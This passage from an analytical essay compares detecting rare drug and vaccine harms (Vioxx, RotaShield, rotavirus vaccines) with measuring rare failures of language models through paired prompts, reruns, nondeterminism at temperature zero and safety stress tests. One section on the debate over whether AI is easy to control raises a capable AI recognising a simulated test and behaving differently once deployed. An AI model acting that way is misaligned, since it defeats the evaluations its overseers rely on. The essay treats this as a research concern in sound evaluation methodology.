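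Merck could point to considerable evidence that had seemed reassuring until then. One pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials found no significant increase in cardiovascular risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an overview published soon after the withdrawal, agrees that large enough randomised trials had not yet produced conclusive evidence. El-Malah and colleagues criticise Merck for dismissing the observational studies as flawed and saying that only randomised trials could measure the risk, but never starting a trial to measure it. The FDA did not require such a trial.

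Bresalier and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have been too short, since the groups in APPROVe did not separate until after 18 months. The 28,000 patients in the pooled analysis contributed about 14,000 patient-years, an average of only six months each. This plausibly explains why the earlier trials missed the harm, but it does not show that Vioxx was safe for 18 months. The confidence interval for that period extends to 2.15, so the rate could have doubled. Bresalier and colleagues also chose to compare the two periods after seeing the data, and much of the later contrast comes from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two-thirds for no obvious reason. Rates of heart failure and related conditions, which the outside committee did not review, began to diverge after about five months, and these conditions affected 17 patients on rofecoxib and four on placebo.

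### Why a doctor would not suspect the drug

If a doctor had 50 patients with the same risks as the people in APPROVe, the doctor would expect about 0.4 clotting events a year among them without Vioxx and 0.75 if they all took it year-round. That is one extra event roughly every three years. Most of the patients are at an age when heart attacks are common, and rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk.

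Even a doctor who knew the true relative risk could not tell whether the drug had caused a particular heart attack. If the drug multiplies the rate of events by 1.92, it causes about 48% of the events among people taking it. The rest would have happened anyway, and nothing about an individual case shows which kind it is. McBride did not have this problem with his three thalidomide babies, but it does arise when a chatbot user has a mental-health crisis.

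Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, think it very unlikely that a doctor in the early 2000s would have connected a heart attack with rofecoxib and reported it. Reporting records support this view. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's collection of suspected drug reactions and found 2,422 reports of heart attacks in which rofecoxib was a suspected cause. Although 93% of these heart attacks happened before the drug was withdrawn, the reports did not amount to a statistical warning until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal.

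### Searching the old records for a warning

Since individual cases could not reveal the harm, several groups have gone back to see when a comparison of rates would have done so.

In November 2004 Merck's chief executive told the US Senat​e that, until the APPROVe trial, the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between rofecoxib and placebo. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues tested this claim by pooling Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials, published and unpublished, which had 20,152 participants. By December 2000 the rate of deaths and clotting events was 2.18 times as high with rofecoxib, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 5.81. By June 2001 the ratio had fallen to 1.35 and just reached the usual 5% threshold for significance.

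Ross and colleagues counted events as the trial doctors reported them, while the chief executive was referring to confirmed events, so his statement does not strictly contradict their finding. Also, repeatedly testing accumulating data will cross the 5% threshold by chance more than 5% of the time. The figures for 2001 are therefore weak proof, but they were a strong reason to start a large placebo-controlled trial of heart risk, three years before the withdrawal.

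Brownstein and colleagues looked instead at heart-attack admissions to two Boston hospitals. They used a method from factory quality control that adds up each month's excess over the normal rate, so a small but persistent rise eventually sets off an alarm. The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. But they had set the threshold to allow one false alarm every 50 months, so the chance of a false alarm by then, after 13 months of monitoring, was nearly one in four. The second alarm is more convincing because it lasted 48 months, from November 2000 to the month after Vioxx was withdrawn.

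While Vioxx was on sale, heart-attack admissions in Boston were 18.5% higher than before and after. The drug alone seems unlikely to explain so large a rise. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for Vioxx and the similar drug celecoxib in 2001. If each lasted a month, about 1.5% of the population was taking one of the two at any time. Doubling these people's risk would raise total heart attacks by 18.5% only if they had accounted for nearly a fifth of heart attacks before taking either drug. Older people have more heart attacks, but probably not that many more, so something else likely contributed to the rise.

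Records that link each patient's prescriptions to their illnesses avoid this problem. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) uses British family doctors' records to study 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure. It analyses the data in two ways.

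The first analysis matched these patients with similar rofecoxib users who had had no such event, and compared how many in each group were taking the drug at the time. It found a significant increase in risk after three years of sales. The second compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with their own use in earlier three-month periods. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as sex or a family history of heart disease. It found a relative risk of 3.94 after two years of sales, in 2001.

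The second method is weakest early on, when a drug's sales are rising, because any recent period is then more likely to include the drug than an earlier one, whether or not the drug does harm. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and their estimate over the full five years falls to 1.83. They also cite a Danish study that found the link after a year and a half. Patadia and colleagues found it even sooner, in the third quarter of 2000, using hospital and family-doctor records from several European countries. But their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and they would have had to wait six months to a year for the data.

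All of these researchers knew which drug and which disease to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have been watching thousands of drug-disease combinations, many of which would have produced false alarms. But VIGOR had already narrowed the search to this combination, and the regulator could have used any of these methods as another check on the naproxen hypothesis.

### Estimates of the harm

McHenry quotes a 2005 estimate by Graham and colleagues that Vioxx may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Their study compared the prescriptions of people who had heart attacks with those of similar people who did not. The number of deaths is less certain than the number of events, because the VIGOR and APPROVe trials recorded about as many cardiovascular deaths with Vioxx as without it. However, neither trial was large enough to rule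 out a moderate increase.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. They multiply 80 million users by 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients, the difference between the two groups in APPROVe. But the patients in APPROVe took the drug for an average of 2.4 years, and many of the 80 million users must have taken it for a much shorter time.

It makes more sense to multiply the extra risk per year by the years of use. American pharmacies filled about 107 million Vioxx prescriptions, according to figures that Brownstein and colleagues collected. At a month each, that is nearly nine million patient-years. APPROVe found 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.25. At that rate, there would have been about 64,000 extra events in the United States, with a range from 17,000 to 111,000. This assumes that ordinary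 users faced the same added risk as the trial's patients from the first month. The total would be lower if the added risk began only after 18 months, and higher if ordinary users were older and sicker than the trial's patients.

El-Malah and colleagues report more than 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx. In November 2007 Merck agreed to settle them for $4.85 billion, without admitting that it was at fault or that the drug had caused the injuries.

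## The RotaShield vaccine: a reaction of about one in ten thousand

Rotavirus infects the gut and causes severe diarrhoea and vomiting in young children. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) estimates that the virus each year put 50,000 American children in hospital and killed 20. Worldwide it killed about 600,000. RotaShield, a live vaccine that infants swallowed at two, four and six months, became the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States on 31 August 1998. Wyeth stopped selling it less than a year later because it caused a bowel blockage in about one infant in 10,000.

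RotaShield's trials were too small for a reaction this rare. They did include the people at risk, unlike the early studies of thalidomide, and they had an untreated group, unlike Merck's VIGOR trial.

### Five cases among 10,054 infants

In intussusception, one segment of the bowel slides into the next, like a closing telescope. This blocks the bowel and can cut off its blood supply. Without treatment, an infant can die. Doctors can often push the bowel back with an enema of air or liquid, but some infants need surgery.

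Infants also get intussusception without any vaccine. Before RotaShield, New York hospitals admitted 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, or about one infant in 2,000 during the first year of life. The risk changes quickly with age. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) cites national rates of 2 cases per 100,000 infant-years at birth, 12 at nine weeks, 62 at about six months and 26 at one year.

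In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 controls. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but there were only six cases. Since 68% of the infants had received the vaccine, there was a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would be in vaccinated infants even if the vaccine had no effect.

If the true risk was one extra case per 10,000, the whole programme would have produced one extra case on average, with a 37% chance of none. One extra case would not have been noticeable among the handful that would have occurred anyway.

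Still, three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill within about a week of a dose. Wyeth listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and the CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after licensing. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, reports that the national reporting system already had a search term for the condition.

### Fifteen reports

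That system, VAERS, collects reports of illness after vaccination. Manufacturers must pass on any they receive, and doctors and parents can send their own. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Surgeons had to free the bowel in eight infants and remove 18 cm of it from one. All the infants recovered.

The 15 reported cases did not look like more than would occur by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would develop intussusception in the week after a dose even if the vaccine had no effect. Of the reported infants vaccinated before June, only 11 had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

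This comparison had two problems. Many cases never reach VAERS, and a later study put its completeness at 47%. The CDC had also used the average rate for the whole first year, although many of the infants were only two or three months old. At the rate for nine-week-olds, chance would produce three or four cases instead of about 15. Some doses went to older infants, so the right figure was between the two.

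The timing was more suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after their first dose. Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, so the CDC also looked at hospital records. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years among members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, and 292 in Minnesota, compared with 45 among Kaiser's never-vaccinated infants. But the rates after a dose were based on only one infant at Kaiser and three in Minnesota, and neither study found a statistically significant difference.

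CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* reports that on 16 July 1999 the agency asked doctors to stop using the vaccine. The agency acted on three sources that were each inconclusive but consistent with one another. Waiting would also do little harm, because the next rotavirus season was at least four months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then.

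A larger investigation had already begun on 27 May, after nine reports to VAERS. It compared infants with and without intussusception in 19 states. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) reports that the risk was highest three to seven days after the first dose, at about 37 times the normal rate. On 22 October the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine (CDC, *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*).

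### How large was the risk?

Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, summarise a workshop at which researchers compared their estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Infants vaccinated per extra case |
|---|---|
| CDC's first estimate | 2,500–5,000 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 19 states | 4,670–9,474 |
| Records of ten managed-care organisations | 11,073 |
| Hospital admissions in 20 states | 13,500–31,500 |
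| Hospital admissions in 10 states | 66,000–302,000 |
| Expert panel at the workshop | about 10,000 (5,000–12,000) |

The two studies of hospital admissions compared total numbers of cases before and during the vaccine's use, without checking which infants had received it. They suggested that RotaShield mostly brought forward cases that would have happened a few weeks later. If so, cases should have dipped after the first three weeks, but Murphy and colleagues did not find a dip.

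The total number of cases was also unlikely to reveal the reaction. Murphy and colleagues estimated that a full national programme would have raised the number of cases by 28%. Only 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine, so the actual rise would have been about 4%, which is hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. The panel called the idea of early triggering intriguing but unproven.

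Kaiser's infants had received 1.7 doses each on average. If that was typical, the 1 million to 1.5 million doses given nationally went to roughly 600,000 to 900,000 infants, and the vaccine caused about 60 to 90 extra cases.

RotaShield probably prevented far more hospital stays than it caused. Peter and Myers put an American child's chance of a hospital stay for rotavirus at 1 in 77, or about 130 stays per 10,000 children. The vaccine prevented most such stays in trials, and it caused about one case of intussusception per 10,000 children. Parents and doctors may judge an injury from a vaccine more harshly than one from a virus, but the balance of benefit and harm was different in countries where rotavirus killed many children. The CDC acknowledged that its advisers' decision might not suit those countries.

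### The price of a larger trial

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and after RotaShield it had to show that RotaTeq did not have the same effect. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which took four years and involved more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. New vaccines usually go on sale after tests in 5,000 to 10,000 people.

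Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, and expected only about eight cases of intussusception if the vaccine was harmless. It could end the trial only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk was 10 or less. The results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet this condition, so Merck enrolled another 10,000.

An independent board checked the running total after every confirmed case and could recommend stopping the trial. One of its two stopping rules was based on the timing of the RotaShield cases. It compared vaccinated infants' cases in the first week after each dose, 21 days in all, with placebo cases over a planned 102 days. If the vaccine did not affect the risk, each case counted had a 21/(21 + 102), or 17%, chance of being in the vaccine group. Three cases would all be in the vaccine group only 0.5% of the time, which was rare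 enough to trigger the rule.

Heyse and colleagues simulated this design with RotaShield's relative risks and found at least an 85% chance that the trial would have stopped early. That figure may be somewhat high. If the vaccine caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, as the panel estimated, 35,000 vaccinated infants would have 3.5 extra cases on average, and the chance of at least three would be about 68%, before counting background cases in either group.

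The final counts below come from *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) for RotaTeq and *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) for GSK's vaccine, Rotarix.

| Vaccine | Infants: vaccine / placebo | Cases: vaccine / placebo | Days counted after each dose | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
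| RotaTeq | 34,035 / 34,003 | 6 / 5 | 42 | 1.6 (0.4–6.4) |
| Rotarix | 31,673 / 31,552 | 6 / 7 | 31 | 0.85 (0.30–2.42) |

These results helped to get both vaccines licensed, but the totals over several weeks did not exclude a risk as large as RotaShield's. For each vaccine, the 95% interval for the difference in risk extends to about 2.2 extra cases per 10,000 infants, twice RotaShield's risk. The trials could, however, detect a cluster of cases in the first week, as RotaShield would have caused. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled more trials and found 37 cases in vaccinated infants and 37 in controls within a year, but its upper limit of 1.39 extra cases per 10,000 still does not exclude RotaShield's risk.

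Even if none of the 34,035 infants given RotaTeq had developed intussusception, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 11,000 by the rule of three.

### What later surveillance found

Both vaccines turned out to carry a smaller risk of the same reaction. In the United States, researchers initially found no increase in intussusception after more than 300,000 first doses of RotaTeq. Parashar and Orenstein (2013) point out in *Intussusception and Rotavirus Vaccination* that this result ruled out only risks above about 1 in 65,000.

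The FDA then sponsored a study of 507,874 first doses. It compared the three weeks after vaccination with the following three weeks in the same infants, adjusting for age. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) reports about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants (interval 0.2 to 3.2), or 1 in 67,000. The earlier study had fallen just short of being able to rule out a risk of this size.

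For Rotarix, Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* cites an estimate of 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 infants, based on six cases within a week of a dose. *The evidence base for rotavirus vaccination in India* gives a range of 1 to 6 per 100,000 for the two vaccines in high- and middle-income countries, and notes that a study in several African countries found no increase.

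Merck's trial would have produced about half an extra case at RotaTeq's estimated risk. Using the same power formula as for Vioxx, researchers would need about ten million infants per group to detect that risk if they counted cases over all 102 days. Counting only the week after the first dose, when very few infants of that age fall ill anyway, would reduce this to about one million, which is still far too many for a trial.

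An AI developer could run ten million prompts through each of two models. But Merck's investigators also had a precise definition of the harm and knew which week to watch, while a developer looking for a failure that nobody has described yet has neither advantage.

Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines. Parashar and Orenstein cite an Australian estimate that vaccinating 85% of infants causes 14 extra cases of intussusception a year and prevents 6,500 hospital stays.

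### Safety actions after approval

Regulators often learn of new risks after approving a product, but they seldom respond by removing it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) or an FDA safety communication, which alerts doctors and the public to a risk. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were communications and three were withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

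The proportion looks much higher for cancer drugs with accelerated approval. The FDA grants this approval on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, had a later safety action. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

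However, Mooghali and colleagues also counted additions to the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which Downing and colleagues left out. Thirty-three of the 52 drugs had such an addition. Six had a new boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 of the 52 (23%) would count under the narrower definition. The cancer drugs also had less time to accumulate events, so the two studies do not show which group was riskier. Within their own sample, Downing and colleagues did find about twice as many events per year among drugs with accelerated approval.

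Neither percentage measures how often trials miss a harm because it is rare, since a new warning may instead concern a group of patients the trials left out or a known side effect that doctors had underestimated. The number of actions also depends on how hard people look for harms. Mooghali and colleagues found actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, and for 24 of the other 39.

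## Running the same prompt many times

In RotaShield's trials, five vaccinated infants developed intussusception, and nobody could tell which of them, if any, would have stayed healthy without the vaccine. Every drug trial has this problem, because researchers observe each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it.

Randomisation avoids this problem for averages. If researchers assign enough patients to two groups at random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. But averages can hide what happened to individuals. If 15 patients in each group have heart attacks, the drug may have done nothing, or it may have caused some heart attacks and prevented just as many. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments, one after the other, but the first may have lasting effects and the disease may change in the meantime.

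An AI developer can run the same prompt with and without one change and compare the outcomes. The change might be a newer version of the model, an extra instruction or a different word, such as the sex of a patient with chest pain. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10 of 1,000 prompts. The developer can check whether both fail on the same ten. If the two sets don't overlap, the new model has fixed ten failures and introduced ten others, which a comparison of totals would miss.

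Most systems generate text partly at random, so one failure with the change and none without it is weak evidence that the change caused the failure. The developer has to run both versions many times. If a prompt fails in 40 of 100 runs with an added instruction and in 2 of 100 without it, the instruction is almost certainly responsible, whether the prompt came from a test or from a user's complaint. A doctor can't repeat one patient's treatment with and without Vioxx, and so can't establish with the same confidence that the drug caused that patient's heart attack.

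### Why pairs need fewer prompts

Some prompts are harder than others, and two models often struggle with the same ones. Suppose A and B are the models' scores on a prompt. If each model gets its own random sample of n prompts, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

[Var(A) + Var(B)] / n

If both models answer the same n prompts, the variance is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] / n

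The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to do well on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and pairing removes a third of the variance. A test with 80% power to detect a three-point difference then needs 969 questions, compared with about 1,450 without pairing.

Pairing can save more than that when failures are rare. By the formula used for Vioxx, a developer needs about 23,500 separate prompts per model to detect a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the new model fails on every prompt that the old one fails on, plus an equal number of others, about 7,800 shared prompts are enough. The developer would then expect about eight prompts on which only the new model fails and none on which only the old one does, a split that chance would rarely produce. However, pairing doesn't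 reduce the number of prompts needed if the two models' failures are unrelated.

Reruns can add to the saving. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. Without pairing or reruns, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty between problems, leaving mainly the randomness of the answers, which averaging removes.

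Wang notes that researchers usually cannot do this outside computing, because people do not completely forget their earlier thoughts and medical treatments "cannot be undone to get more independent samples". All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the savings may differ for rare harms.

### Belrose and Pope's argument

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use the ability to reset a model as part of a much broader argument that AI can be controlled. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In a passage quoted by Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they write that researchers can test an AI in many simulated environments, with and without a change to its workings, and reset its memories each time. This makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and stops the AI from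 adapting to what the researchers do. Psychologists can't do this because their subjects remember the last experiment.

For current language models, most of this is right. The numbers that make up a model do not change while it answers, so the thousandth test can start from the same state as the first. Byrnes accepts that, but expects the most powerful future AI to keep learning as it works, as human brains do. Even reading a newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one researchers had tested. Its developer could still experiment on a saved copy, but the copies in use would gradually become less like it.

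Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that people who can experiment on AI still may not be able to produce every problem in advance. It accepts that experiments are easier on AI than on people while the AI is less capable than people, but warns that a more capable AI might recognise a simulated environment and behave differently once it could confirm that it was in the real world. Resetting the model would not solve this problem. A reset erases any memory of earlier tests, but if something in the prompt gives the test away, the model receives the same clue on every run.

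These objections are mainly about future systems. The phrase "perfectly reproducible" is too strong even for present ones.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one.

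Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same, and at 0.5 they become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. At temperature zero the software always picks the likeliest token, so the process should be deterministic, meaning that the same prompt produces the same answer every time.

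*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of this assumption. The company's researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight.

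The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Models perform a huge number of these additions for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences between runs to changes in batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together. Many programmers instead blame the graphics chip, whose many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results matched exactly.

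A large batch has enough work for each core to complete whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the person sending the prompt cannot see or control. The effect is usually tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally likely. The rest of the output can then change too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

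The researchers fixed this by writing "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55. Improving one of the routines reduced it to 42 seconds.

### The cost of identical answers

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted batch-invariant routines, but the loss of speed remains a problem. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one user in a batch needs a reproducible answer, everyone's requests must go through the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56% in its test. It proposes instead generating text with the fast routines, checking it afterwards and redoing any part that does not match the reproducible version.

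*CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape. Most fast routines give the same result for a token anywhere in a batch as long as the batch keeps the same shape, so the server can keep using them. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the answer can also change depending on how the server divides up long prompts and whether it reuses or recalculates earlier work. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no evaluation of an equivalent fix.

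At temperatures above zero, the developer must also repeat the random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the "seed", the starting value of the random number generator, makes those choices repeatable but not the arithmetic. Even when both are repeatable, a seed helps little in comparing two models. Wang calls this method brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

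*LLM-42* suggests that the overhead may be why developers mostly reserve deterministic runs for debugging and verification. These runs let an engineer reproduce a failure exactly and then change one thing. A developer measuring how often a model fails does not need identical answers, because users will not get identical answers either.

Lowering the temperature to make a test less noisy can make its results misleading. Suppose a model, at the temperature its users get, answers one yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time and another 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Miller shows that this effect can change the average score and triple the variance between questions, and advises against adjusting the temperature unless the goal is to study the model at the new setting.

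### More runs or more prompts

Suppose a developer runs N prompts K times each and calculates the overall failure rate. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour in a single run. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

B/N + W/(NK)

B is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much elicitation probabilities differ across prompts. W is the within-prompt variance, the average of q(1 − q) across prompts, where q is a prompt's elicitation probability. Running the same prompts more times reduces only the term containing W, while adding more prompts reduces both terms.

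For example, suppose 1% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%. W is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and B is 0.01 × 0.5² − 0.005² = 0.002475. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of the estimate's error.

| Different prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
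| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.007 |

Running 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each is no more precise than running about 2,000 different prompts once each. Using the same million runs on a million different prompts makes the standard error 22 times smaller. Most of the benefit of rerunning comes from the first ten runs of each prompt.

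The variance between prompts (B) and the variance within them (W) always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate, so how useful reruns are depends on the split. If every prompt had the same 0.5% chance of failing, B would be zero and a million runs of one prompt would be as good as one run each of a million different prompts. W would be zero if 0.5% of prompts always failed and the rest never did, and reruns would then add nothing.

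Correctness benchmarks seem to fall about halfway between these extremes. Wang finds that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is now the model's average score, describes the variation between questions well. Under that distribution B and W are equal, so even unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error of one model's score by only 29%. The example in the table has almost the same split. This split may not hold for a rare harm, and a developer can measure it only by running at least some prompts more than once.

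Treating the million runs of 1,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.007 points when the true figure was 0.16. Miller warns against pooling answers this way, and gives a similar warning about groups of related questions. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. Similarly, if a developer has a program reword one prompt in 1,000 ways, the result may be closer to 1,000 reruns than to 1,000 new prompts.

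The standard error is also reliable only if the sample contains some of the prompts that fail. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 can cause a failure, a random set of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. The developer could then rerun the set any number of times and find no failures.

### Three runs and a hundred

Rerunning a prompt is most informative about that prompt. If a prompt elicits a failure 5% of the time, the model will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, but 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. Most safety benchmarks run each prompt only once or a few times, so they can easily record such a prompt as safe.

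*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared the two approaches on four models. The 90 prompts came from a safety benchmark and covered 18 kinds of risk, including fraud and weapons. Broadwater ran each prompt at temperature zero, first three times to get a conventional benchmark score, where 1 is perfect, and then 100 times to get a failure rate. Another language model graded the answers. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B, had similar benchmark scores but very different failure rates.

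| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 3 runs per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failure rate, 100 runs per prompt | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No clear refusal of a harmful request | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0.0% |

Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs can hide large differences in reliability, but the number of runs cannot explain the whole gap. With the same prompts and temperature, three runs should on average give the same failure rate as 100, only less precisely. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An answer that did not clearly refuse a harmful request earned half a point in the benchmark but counted as a full failure in the longer test. But applying the benchmark's scoring to the longer test gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, still well below the published scores. Something else must have differed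 between the two tests, perhaps the way the grader judged the answers.

The failure rates from the longer test still show that the two models fail in different ways. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is useless to a criminal, while most of Gemma's were answers without a clear refusal. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS by the broadest definition, 4.2 times as often if only harmful answers count, and 11 times as often if missing refusals count but plain gibberish does not. A company would need to decide which failures matter to it before using these rates to choose between the models.

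The longer test also suggests that temperature zero isn't necessarily the cautious setting. When Broadwater raised the temperature to 0.8, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3%, while the other three models' rates changed little.

Each model's failure rate is calculated from 9,000 answers to only 90 prompts. If the answers were independent, the standard error of Gemma's rate would be about 0.4 percentage points. Because many answers share a prompt, the standard error could be up to about 4 points when the rate is used as an estimate for similar prompts in general. Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which prompts were chosen.

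Broadwater converts Gemma's failure rate into about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries, but stresses that the rates depend on the test conditions. The forecast would hold only if users' queries were like the 90 prompts, which came from a benchmark designed to probe risky behaviour. Most people's questions are much more ordinary, so the real failure rate is probably far lower, but rerunning the 90 prompts cannot show how much lower.

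## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Two prompts can each pass 100 runs without a failure even if one fails once in 1,000 runs and the other once in a billion. A test that only counts failures would give both the same score. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a failure. They then worked out how fast the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows, and extended that trend to much larger numbers of prompts. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

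### A probability from a prompt that passed

The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability p(x), its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour in a single run. A developer can estimate this by running the prompt many times, but that takes too many runs when p(x) is tiny. If the developer is worried about one particular answer, they can instead feed the prompt and that answer through the model once and read off the probability the model calculates for each token of the answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, even if the model has never given it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005 has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

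Drug trials have no equivalent. Of the 10,054 infants vaccinated in RotaShield's trials, 10,049 did not develop intussusception, and their records don't show whether a particular infant had a 1 in 100 risk or none at all. Blood tests sometimes come closer, since raised liver enzymes can reveal slight damage in a patient who never falls ill. But an enzyme level is not a probability, and researchers have to know which organ to test.

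The AI developer also has to know what to look for. The shortcut gives the probability of one exact wording, but a model can usually convey the same information in many others.

### From one prompt to a whole deployment

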